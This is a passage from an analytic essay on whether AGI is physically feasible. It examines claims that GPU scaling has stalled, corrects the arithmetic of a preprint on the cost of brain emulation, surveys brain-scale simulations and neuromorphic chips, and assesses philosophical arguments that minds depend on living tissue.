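Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within about a week in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice-president at the AI cloud company Together AI, in charge of kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the essay. Fu argues that developers are far from fully using the chips they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% utilisation, and inference (running a finished model) often achieves less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover much of the unused capacity,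 and training in 4-bit arithmetic to bring further gains.

There is certainly some room to raise utilisation, but the training and inference figures mean different things. Training processes many examples at once, so it reuses each weight many times, and its low utilisation comes largely from causes other than the memory bottleneck, such as chips waiting for data from each other. Perfect software could raise training utilisation fivefold at most. Low utilisation in inference is partly due to the memory bottleneck. The single H100 with ten users reached only 3% without any bad programming, and it needed more memory to do better. Dettmers could cite Fu's inference figure as evidence for his own case.

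Together AI expects better design to deliver "the next order of magnitude in performance." That seems plausible if doubling or tripling utilisation is combined with a move to numbers with fewer bits. But it is a one-off gain of the kind Dettmers describes. Training compute for leading models has been growing fivefold a year, and a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth at that pace.

Fu's other point is that models lag behind hardware. The models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to appear. Dettmers, in contrast, thought Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, supports Fu here. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared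 with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, so much of the faster progress may come from a new method rather than newer chips. The index has also risen in a straight line while compute grew exponentially, as Dettmers's rule about linear progress predicts, but this is weak evidence because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

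The two men discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They agreed that AI's effect on the world depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Both were enthusiastic about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Fu said that agents could already write even GPU kernels, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Fu defends the prospect of generally useful AI, which Dettmers hardly disputes, while Dettmers argues against the idea of a machine that can do everything humans do, including physical work.

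### Have GPUs stopped improving?

The claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is false as stated. Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, and anyone looking only at that period would have had good reason to think progress had stopped. It then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, took over most new spending.

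Blackwell gained from 4-bit arithmetic, which is on Dettmers's list of one-off features, so a comparison in a single number format is a fairer test of his claim. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about AI computing, puts the full cost of a large H100 system at about $45,000 per chip, with each chip doing 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s. A Blackwell system costs about $55,000 per chip, with each chip doing 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The cost of 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s therefore fell from about $45,000 to $22,000 in about two years.

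Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each specification. They left out 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, partly because they think it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter.

| | Growth per year | Growth per year, per dollar |
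|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% |

These trends cover the whole period, so they don't show what happened after 2018. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA introduced 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, so half of the features Dettmers lists came before the supposed peak. Hardware support for 16-bit numbers and then tensor cores raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. If I remove that gain from the trend, performance per dollar still grows by roughly a quarter each year.

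The memory rows are much better evidence for Dettmers. Bandwidth per dollar grows 8% a year, so it takes about nine years to double, while arithmetic per dollar doubles in two. If that continued, a growing share of each new chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

The newest chips partly correct this. Rubin has four times the H100's dense 16-bit arithmetic but about six times its memory bandwidth. The 70-billion-weight model, with its weights cut to 4 bits each, would give a single user about 550 to 630 tokens a second on a Rubin, compared with 48 on the H100. The shorter weights account for a factor of two and faster memory for the rest. Tokens per second per watt rose 3.5- to 5-fold in four years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar pattern across the industry. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of hardware performance that counts memory and communication between chips as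 well as arithmetic. By this measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Dettmers has a stronger case on energy. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency has improved by roughly 40% a year over the long run, and 16-bit arithmetic has fallen well behind that pace since the H100. Ordinary chips are still far from their estimated efficiency limit, but that doesn't answer Dettmers's concern about memory, because the estimate covers arithmetic.

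### Better chips or more chips

AI developers can get more computation by using better chips or by buying more chips, but only gains from better chips count against the claim that GPUs have stopped improving. Epoch's figures make it possible to roughly separate the two.

| | Total growth per year | From better chips | From buying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 1.4× | 3.5× (spending) |
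| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.2× | 1.4× | 2.3× (electrical power) |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.7× (spending) |

For training, dividing Epoch AI's figure for growth in compute by its figure for growth in cost gives 1.4 for better value. For the largest data centre, the total combines the long-run efficiency trend with Epoch AI's finding that record power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The periods don't match exactly, so the table is only a rough guide.

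Dettmers is right that most of the growth in training compute has come from spending. This isn't new, since training costs have been rising exponentially for years. AI therefore depends less on better chips than he suggests. If chips stopped improving but spending kept rising at the same rate, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year, doubling about every seven months instead of every five.

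Spending can't rise at that rate for long. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run would spend $150 billion on one four years later. The supply of chips is also a limit. Training compute for leading models grows twice as fast as the computing power of all the chips sold, so the share of the world's chips needed for the largest runs doubles every year. A run that took 3% of them would need nearly all of them five years later. Growth in training compute therefore has to slow down at some point, whether or not GPUs keep improving.

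### An earlier forecast, and the next two years

Dettmers made a similar prediction around 2020, when he wrote on the forum LessWrong, as tim_dettmers, that AGI would be physically impossible with classical computers. He cited limits such as the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed and the speed of light, and expected hardware to reach them "within a couple of years." He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, plus one or two from networks that spread better across many chips. He also expected a maximum size for clusters, beyond which adding GPUs would make training slower. His only remaining hope for AGI was a quantum computer in about 2035 to 2037.

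He defined AGI differently then, as human-level intelligence that didn't make "silly" mistakes, and he didn't mention physical work. Under a definition that allowed such mistakes and only required a machine to solve problems better than humans on average, he largely agreed with another forecaster in the discussion.

Since 2020 the compute behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI. That is the most Dettmers allowed for, although compute isn't the same as capability. The maximum cluster size he predicted hasn't appeared either. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits. His own 2015 estimate for the human brain was 10²¹. At 20% utilisation the site would deliver about a third of that, and its total doesn't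 prove that one program could use every chip at once. Still, it doesn't fall "very, very far short of human processing capabilities", which is what he had predicted.

In December 2025 he forecast one or two more years of scaling, which means until the end of 2027 at the latest. The first year has passed without scaling reaching a limit. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months, slower than in the surge of 2023 but still very fast. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started building much of the capacity they will use in 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2. Growth will probably continue past 2027, though perhaps not for many years.

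A slowdown in hardware wouldn't stop progress in software, and Dettmers provides some of the best evidence for this. He notes in his essay that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach frontier performance without enormous resources. His own team at Ai2 built a coding agent starting with 32 GPUs. In *The best model for your team?*, he puts the cost of training such a model at $700, though that covers only specialising an existing model that someone else had trained at far greater expense.

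## Whether ordinary processors can imitate the brain's wiring

A brain is a three-dimensional network of about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, that work at the same time without a shared clock. A GPU is a flat, clocked chip that keeps most of its memory apart from its arithmetic. *The Dimensionality Gap* (Mishra, 2026), a preprint posted in March, argues that this mismatch makes it "infeasible at any realistic engineering timescale" to emulate a whole brain on such chips. The argument is based on three calculated barriers, in communication, memory bandwidth and energy.

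### What one computer needs to imitate another

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any other machine's procedure if it has a description of that machine. Real computers have this property, called universality, as far as their memory allows. Any digital computer can run any other's program, though it may need much more time and memory.

To imitate a network of neurons, a computer stores a few numbers for each neuron's state and a list of addresses for its connections, with a delay for each connection. These addresses and delays represent the network's three-dimensional shape. The computer then runs the network in small steps of simulated time, such as a millisecond. In each step it adds up each neuron's inputs, works out whether the neuron fires and passes any spike to the addresses on the list. It processes the neurons one after another but advances simulated time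 only after updating all of them, so the result is the same as if they had worked simultaneously.

Simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons at a thousand steps per second requires 86 trillion updates for each simulated second. If each neuron fires once a second, each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses also delivers one spike, which adds 100 trillion operations. A processor that handled a billion of these updates and deliveries per second would take about two days to simulate one second. A million such processors would take about a fifth of a second if they could exchange data fast enough.

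A computer's architecture affects how efficiently it can imitate the brain, but not whether imitation is possible. Efficiency can still matter a great deal, since a mind that needed two days for each second of thought would be useless for most work. Universality covers only processes that follow computable rules. Computers have to round continuous quantities such as voltages, but neurons are noisy enough that this probably does little harm.

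### Traffic across a flat chip

The communication barrier concerns how many messages can cross from one half of a machine to the other. If N nodes fill a volume, the boundary between the halves is a surface, and the number of links across it grows as N^(2/3). On a flat chip, the boundary is a line, and the number of links grows only as N^(1/2). Mishra divides the volume's growth rate by the chip's to get N^(1/6), then multiplies the result by 7,000, the number of connections an average neuron has.

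The preprint gives the sixth root of 8.6 × 10¹⁰ as 660, but it is about 66, so the overhead should be about 460,000, not 4.6 million. The formula divides traffic by capacity, which gives the number of rounds of communication the whole network needs in each time step. Mishra then makes a more serious mistake by treating this as the number of data movements for each neuron and multiplying it by 10 billion firing neurons. A scaling law like this also leaves out constant factors, so it shows how fast the overhead grows but not how large it is.

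A flat chip has fewer paths across its middle than a brain does, but each path can carry far more traffic. A wire on a chip can carry a billion signals a second, while a neuron fires about once a second. Many connections can therefore share one wire if each message includes an address. This also addresses the objection that chips have too few metal layers for brain-like wiring. An address for one of 86 billion neurons fits in 5 bytes. Each spike would need to cross the middle of the machine only once, because the receiving half could copy it to all its targets there. If every neuron fired once a second and every spike crossed, the traffic would be about 430 gigabytes per second, an eighth of a single H100's memory bandwidth.

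### Bandwidth for every synapse

When a neuron fires, a conventional processor has to read the weight of each of its synapses and update each receiving neuron. Mishra allows 4 bytes for the reading and 4 for the writing. At one spike per second, the bandwidth is

86 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses × 8 bytes = 4.8 petabytes per second.

The multiplication is right, but the inputs imply 600 trillion synapses, while the preprint gives a figure of 100 trillion elsewhere. The lower count would reduce the requirement to 0.8 petabytes per second.

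Mishra compares 4.8 petabytes with the H100's 3.35 terabytes and finds that the chip falls short by a factor of about 1,400. This matters only if the whole brain must run on one chip. About 1,400 H100s, or 220 to 250 Rubins, would together have enough bandwidth. At the earlier estimate of $45,000 per chip for a complete system, the H100s would cost about $65 million. Scientists already run single programs on much larger machines. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes a climate model that used 20,480 chips of the H100's generation at once on JUPITER, a German supercomputer.

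The preprint makes a better argument that a neuron's targets lie scattered across memory, and GPUs reach only 1–10% of their peak bandwidth when they fetch scattered data. This raises the requirement to between 14,000 and 140,000 H100s. The lower figure is still smaller than the JUPITER job. The higher figure would require a very large AI data centre, though the largest has the computing power of ten times that many H100s.

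### The energy bill

Mishra estimates that simulating the whole brain would take 6 kilowatts, assuming 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second at 60 picojoules each. Mishra gets the 60 picojoules by dividing the H100's 700 watts by a peak of about 10¹³ operations per second. But the chip's dense 16-bit peak is about 495 trillion multiply-adds per second, so each one takes about 1.4 picojoules. At that rate, the arithmetic for the whole brain would need about 140 watts.

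Correcting this hardly reduces the GPU's energy use, because most of the energy goes into moving data. At 5 picojoules per bit, the figure Ho and colleagues use, moving 8 bytes takes 320 picojoules. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is 32 kilowatts, about half of the preprint's lower estimate of 60 kilowatts for a complete system. According to the preprint, the brain uses 0.2 picojoules per operation with everything included. The brain's advantage is therefore about 1,600-fold, larger than the 300-fold gap Mishra calculates.

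The abstract uses the upper estimate of 6 megawatts, which is 100 times 60 kilowatts. Mishra attributes this factor to differences in memory design but doesn't derive it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 32 kilowatts cost $3.20 an hour and 6 megawatts cost $600. The lower price would be affordable for much of the work humans do, while the higher one would make sense only for exceptional tasks. There is enough power for either, since the world's AI data centres had enough in late 2025 to run 5,000 machines of 6 megawatts.

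### What the preprint concedes

Mishra's preprint is much more cautious in its limitations section than in its introduction. There, Mishra describes the barriers as lower bounds and accepts that a large enough GPU cluster could overcome them by brute force. Mishra estimates that this would take 10,000 to a million GPUs and calls it impractical. AI companies have built clusters across most of that range, so the real objection is that nobody has a good enough reason to use one to imitate neurons.

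The barriers also apply only to brain emulation. Mishra says that language models may not need brain-like hardware, that the analysis doesn't address other routes to AGI, and that emulating a brain may not be enough for AGI.

The proposed remedy, which is also mostly silicon, is a stack of at least ten layers of brain-like circuits joined by optical links. Memory makers already stack up to 12 layers, but keeping a stack of processors cool is an unsolved problem. The first device would have a billion neurons and use at most 500 watts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would use at most 43 kilowatts, not far below the lower estimate for GPUs.

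### Simulations on the scale of a human brain

Six months after the preprint, researchers at Sun Yat-sen University published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran on conventional processors, using 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, 2026). LineShine topped the world supercomputer ranking in June without using any GPUs, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026).

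| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | simple | 32 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | detailed | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku |
| Random test network (2025) | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | simple | 1,024 GPUs |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simple | 14,012 GPUs |
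| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | simple | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |

A simple model treats each neuron as a single point. Dueweke's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the mouse simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer instead models the biophysics of each neuron and covers 86 connected regions. The simulation used about eight times as many nodes as CerebroSim for roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons, although the two machines' nodes differ greatly. The level of detail affects the computing power needed as much as the number of neurons does.

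CerebroSim is a fairly direct test of the bandwidth barrier. Each node has two processors, each with about 4 terabytes per second of fast memory bandwidth, so the nodes together have about 147 petabytes per second, 30 times the preprint's requirement. But Mishra is right that brain-like networks use conventional hardware inefficiently. The simulation sustained 24 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak.

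Communication was also difficult because the average message between processes was 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Spikes take time to travel in real brains, and in the model this delay averages about 76 time steps. Feng and colleagues used the delay to bundle small messages going the same way and to send them while the processors did other work. When the team enlarged both the network and the machine 128-fold, a run took only about a tenth longer.

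Adding processors will not make such a simulation arbitrarily fast. When the team spread half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71%, because computation no longer took long enough to overlap with all the communication between nodes. Feng and colleagues don't report how CerebroSim's speed compares with a real brain's. The macaque model in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

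Golosio and colleagues estimate that the JUPITER supercomputer could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, similar to the human cortex. Each of the 1,024 GPUs they used held about 2.5 billion synapses. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would take about 40,000 GPUs.

None of these simulations thinks. CerebroSim uses brain scans to set how many neurons each small block of tissue contains and how strongly the blocks connect, but it chooses the individual connections at random. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Fixed synapses also save memory, because the software can regenerate each one from a random-number seed instead of storing it. A simulated brain that learned would have to store the weights of its synapses. At 4 bytes each, 100 trillion weights would take 400 terabytes, which would fit in the LineShine nodes' more than 10,000 terabytes of memory.

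The main thing missing is knowledge of the brain. Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists don't yet have reliable enough data to model it across the whole brain, and no technique records every spike in a large brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, meaningful progress is limited to small animals. Simulations of the worm *C. elegans* that include its body and surroundings now reproduce basic behaviours, an advance on what Carlsmith described in 2020. Models of the fruit fly's whole brain successfully predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) suggests that scientists could recreate a small animal's brain function within several years, and that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime".

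### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's design in hardware. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the units in Intel's Loihi 2 exchange spikes without a common clock, memory and processing are located together, and activity is sparse, so most of the chip is idle at any moment. Sandia received the largest Loihi 2 machine, Hala Point, in early 2024.

Hala Point has 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel lists 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. The total memory bandwidth is 16 petabytes per second, over three times what Mishra says a human brain needs. The chips are flat and made of silicon, so neither a flat layout nor silicon causes the bandwidth barrier.

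Hala Point stores so little that holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 of these machines, which together could draw 2 megawatts. At one byte per synapse, 1,250 H100s would hold the same number and draw less than half as much power. Memory inside a processor takes up much more space per bit than the H100's separate memory, so putting all the memory inside the processors requires far more chips.

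Neuromorphic chips have used far less energy than ordinary processors on small tasks. *All On-Board* (2026) reports that a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. During training, it drew 600 times less power than an ordinary processor and updated its weights 2.8 times as fast, so it used less than a thousandth of the energy. A GPU used about 1,000 times as much energy as the Loihi 2, but it was running different software, and a task this small leaves most of a GPU idle.

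IBM's NorthPole chip is modeled less closely on the brain. It has memory beside each of its 256 cores, but it computes with ordinary numbers instead of spikes. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. A large language model would need hundreds of these chips because each has only about 200 megabytes of memory.

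Chinese groups have built newer machines. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, which simulates billions of neurons on roughly the power a household uses. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports on a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. The 478-fold figure is for modelling brain structures, and the comparison is with NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, so it is weak evidence of how the chip would run a language model.

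### Why GPUs still do most of the work

Language models are a harder test for neuromorphic chips than balancing a pole. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model with 370 million weights, spread over 24 chips and redesigned to avoid the usual matrix multiplications. The speed and energy figures are partly estimates from a preliminary version. The example model with 70 billion weights, which fits on one H100, would fill more than half of Hala Point.

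GPUs also lose much of their energy disadvantage when they serve many users at once. Intel's figures for its neuromorphic system Hala Point, 380 trillion synaptic operations per second at up to 2,600 watts, imply about 7 picojoules per operation, including access to the stored weight. An H100 needs about 41 picojoules for a single user, but only about 2 when 100 users share each fetched weight. Neuromorphic chips are therefore better suited to a robot or sensor, which has one stream of data and a small battery, than to a data centre with thousands of customers.

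Spiking networks are also harder to train. The standard method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Researchers get around this by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training, which works but is only an approximation. GPUs have also had nearly two decades of software written for them. When it introduced Loihi 2, Intel said the neuromorphic field still needed shared software and common benchmarks.

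In December 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture modelled on the brain, Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*. His benchmark is the brain's power use of 20 watts. The new design would arrive between 2036 and 2041, so Intel doesn't seem to expect a neuromorphic chip to replace GPUs soon, even though it has a leading one.

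## Whether a mind needs living tissue to run affordably

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's spikes and some of its layout, but leave out nearly all of its chemistry. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), by the University of Edinburgh philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, argues that the chemistry matters because the brain does so much with so little energy by exploiting the particular properties of living cells. She concludes that no digital machine could match all the brain's abilities at a feasible cost. If she is right, better chip layouts and transistors will not solve the problem.

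### Mousetraps and Morse code

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 to describe formal systems such as chess and binary arithmetic, which consist of tokens and rules for handling them. People can build the same formal system from almost any material that has enough distinguishable states, and Haugeland treated all other differences between materials as matters of convenience. In Morse code, for example, only the difference between short and long signals matters, so a lamp, a whistle or a pencil can produce the same message.

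Multiple realisability is a weaker property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines it as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. A mousetrap is multiply realisable because it can use a spring, glue or a cage, but it has to hold a real mouse, which no pattern of flashing lights can do. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses such cases to distinguish the two properties. If minds are like mousetraps, octopuses and humans could both have them, but computers might not be able to.

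Many philosophers think that minds, like Morse code, can be realized in different physical media, because they think the brain computes and computation is a formal procedure. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, calls this view common and lists seven works that express it.

Chirimuuta thinks the view depends on an ambiguity in the word "abstract". Williams distinguishes the two meanings in *Two senses of medium independence*. A triangle is abstract because it is a mathematical object, while a metro map is abstract because it leaves out the streets. Computational models of the brain are abstract in the way the map is. Neuroscientists leave out most of the chemistry to keep their models simple, which doesn't show that the brain could work without it. Engineers designed digital computers to carry out formal systems,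 but brains did not evolve for that purpose.

A simpler argument for medium independence is the earlier point that a proof is equally valid whether a person or a chip produces it. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, fairly objects that this confuses a process with its output. Producing the same proof doesn't show that a chip and a brain reached it in the same way, or that the chip could do so as efficiently. But a chip that reliably produces proofs by a different process is still doing the cognitive work.

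### Two conditions

Chirimuuta sets aside what is possible in principle and asks what is feasible. A computer the size of a planet might be able to run a program, but nobody will build one. She calls a system's abilities practically medium independent if they meet two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the abilities that scientists have observed in the system.

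Inorganic materials and living cells, for example, are "fundamentally different". "Feasible" means possible with the resources humans can reasonably be estimated to have, without unrealistic future technology. A system that fails either condition is practically medium dependent.

Most existing computers pass this test. Some old analogue machines calculated with a rotating metal disc, and a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. Chirimuuta also thinks engineers could build computers from very different chemicals that do the same tasks as silicon ones, though somewhat less efficiently. Quantum computers probably fail it, because no classical machine could match their speed on certain problems.

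She argues that the brain fails because no single description of it meets both conditions. Today's artificial neural networks meet the first because they run on chips, but they reproduce only some of the brain's abilities. A description that included every relevant molecule might meet the second, but it would take far too much computation to run.

Neuroscientists don't know whether a description between these extremes would be enough. Chirimuuta acknowledges this and cites a highly simplified model of part of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She therefore needs a reason to expect the details to matter.

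### The argument from thrift

Her reason comes from evolution:

1. A practically medium-independent system makes no use of most of its material's properties, because a different material wouldn't have them.
2. This wastes those properties, and the system needs further resources to stop them from interfering.
3. Neurons are expensive to build and run, so evolution couldn't afford so much waste.
4. The brain therefore probably relies on the particular properties of living cells, and nothing made of a fundamentally different material could feasibly do everything it does.

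Chirimuuta illustrates the first two steps with the example of a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, each position carries one bit. If an observer can tell 32 angles apart, each position carries five bits. The second code carries more information but is easier to misread, and it would be hard to transfer to a candle. *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of a computer's fan, which uses energy just to keep heat from interfering with the calculation.

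The third step is also plausible. The brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest. Much of its signalling uses low-energy chemical reactions over short distances, while spikes, which take more energy, carry messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Many of these reactions also help keep the cell alive, so some of the signalling takes little extra energy.

But the argument includes no estimate of how much extra energy medium independence requires, and the conclusion depends on that amount. A human brain that used 100 times as much energy would need 2 kilowatts, about 20 times what the whole body uses at rest, and no person could eat enough to power it. Electricity for a machine drawing 2 kilowatts would cost 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a company could afford to run many designs that would use too much energy to evolve in animals.

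Spikes are also a partial exception to the argument. They are roughly all-or-nothing signals, like Morse code, so they depend less on their physical medium than most of the brain's chemistry does. They use more energy than chemical signals but are faster and more reliable over a distance, and evolution seems to have favored them where those benefits were large enough.

### The price of programmability

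Chirimuuta draws on the biophysicist Michael Conrad, whose *The brain-machine disanalogy* (1989) argues that making a machine easier to program makes it harder to evolve, and vice versa. According to Langdon's notes on an earlier chapter by Conrad, Conrad considered a real system programmable if its user's manual is finite. Each instruction must then do what the manual says, whatever the temperature or the small differences between transistors, so the designer has to suppress the quirks that evolution would exploit.

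Conrad thought this made programmable machines too inefficient to match the cognitive abilities of living things. He did not think it ruled out artificial intelligence, since he accepted that people could in principle build efficient machines that nobody can program. The trade-off is real, but that doesn't establish how large the penalty is. AI chips have also reduced the penalty since 1989 by giving up some flexibility. An H100, for example, does most of its arithmetic in specialised tensor cores.

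### Analogue and digital costs

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar worked out when it is worthwhile to compute with a device's own physics. An analogue circuit represents a number as a quantity such as a voltage and uses the device's physical behaviour to calculate. For example, two currents that flow into the same wire add together, while a digital adder needs about two dozen transistors for a single column of binary digits. But noise limits the precision of the analogue sum.

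Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, concludes that analogue computation uses less energy than digital at low precision and more at high precision. In an analogue circuit limited by thermal noise, each extra bit of precision takes about four times the energy, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes about 256 times as much. The same step in a digital multiplier takes only about four times as much.

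This supports Chirimuuta's premise for the kind of work neurons do, which probably needs only a few bits of precision. Sarpeshkar's 1998 paper *Analog Versus Digital* proposes that a mixture of analogue and digital computation is the most efficient and that the brain probably uses one.

However, his own devices are evidence against her conclusion, because they get these savings from electronics. A designer can exploit silicon's own properties, just as evolution exploited those of cells. One of his devices is a processor for cochlear implants, which restore hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. It analyses sound with analogue circuits and runs on 251 microwatts, a twentieth of the power of a conventional design that digitises the sound first, and it is partly programmable, with 86 adjustable parameters. Another, a radio chip modelled on the inner ear, uses a hundredth of the power of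 a system that digitises its input directly.

Sarpeshkar estimates that the brain uses about 0.2 femtojoules per floating-point operation. A Rubin chip at its 4-bit peak uses about 300 times as much. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit of ordinary digital chips works out at 0.21 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, almost the same as the brain's figure. That estimate leaves out memory traffic. Sarpeshkar's figure also implies that the brain does about 10¹⁷ operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. If the brain does fewer, each one uses more energy, and chips need to improve less to match it. Digital arithmetic could therefore plausibly become as efficient as the brain's, even without analogue techniques.

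### Simulating the chemistry

Chirimuuta's strongest evidence that the details matter comes from Cao, who argues that the brain's metabolic and information processes are "inextricably intertwined". The molecule ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and carries signals between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through tissue and affects neurons without passing through a synapse. Cells called astrocytes, which don't fire spikes, help regulate synapses and can directly affect behaviour, including startle responses in fruit flies.

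These facts complicate a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If a neuron's inputs and outputs include dozens of chemicals, such as nitric oxide, its replacement has to detect and release them too, and it may need to be built much like a cell. A machine made entirely of artificial parts doesn't have this problem, because its chips can send each other a number that represents the concentration of nitric oxide instead of releasing the gas.

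Updating the numbers still takes computation. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a great deal of it. Chirimuuta says researchers have yet to estimate what it would take to simulate the chemical side of a neural circuit, and that an estimate would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or is cosmic in scale.

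Sarpeshkar calculates that a cell uses about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each biochemical operation that consumes energy. At that rate, a 20-watt brain can perform at most roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ of these operations per second.

| FLOP to simulate each operation | H100s at peak | Power for the chips | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 175 megawatts | $17,500 |
| 100 | 25 million | 17.5 gigawatts | $1.75 million |

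The computation in the first row would need about a sixth of the computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre. The second would take more than half the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025. The calculation omits reactions that need no energy, such as molecules drifting and binding, and including them could raise the total a great deal. But the total could also be too high, because many of the operations counted only keep cells alive, and a program could treat large groups of similar reactions together.

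On these numbers, Chirimuuta is right that nobody could afford to run a mind by simulating all its chemistry on today's digital chips. But the obstacle may not be fundamental. Analogue chips might run the simulation much more cheaply, because the current through a transistor operating below its threshold voltage follows much the same mathematics as a chemical reaction. Sarpeshkar says this could let a chip mimic large chemical networks "very efficiently", potentially a million times faster than the real ones. He and a colleague have designed circuits for such reactions, but a brain would be far harder to model than a small network.

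### Energy and substrate independence

Chirimuuta credits the philosopher Paul Thagard with an earlier version of the energy argument. In 2022, Thagard argued against substrate independence (another name for medium independence). He reasoned that information processing depends on energy and energy use depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material.

Thagard is right that the material affects how much energy a calculation takes, and an animal or machine that runs out of energy stops calculating. But that doesn't mean a different material can't do the calculation with enough energy. Thagard doesn't conclude that AI is impossible. He says that whether human thought can run on a computer is an empirical question, and that AI might succeed by methods unlike human ones.

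### What the extra energy buys

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, accepts much of the same premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes a machine that would learn to use the quirks of its own analogue hardware. It would need very little power, but its knowledge would work only on that hardware and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. A younger machine could learn by imitating the older one's outputs, which he compares to education, "a slow and painful process".

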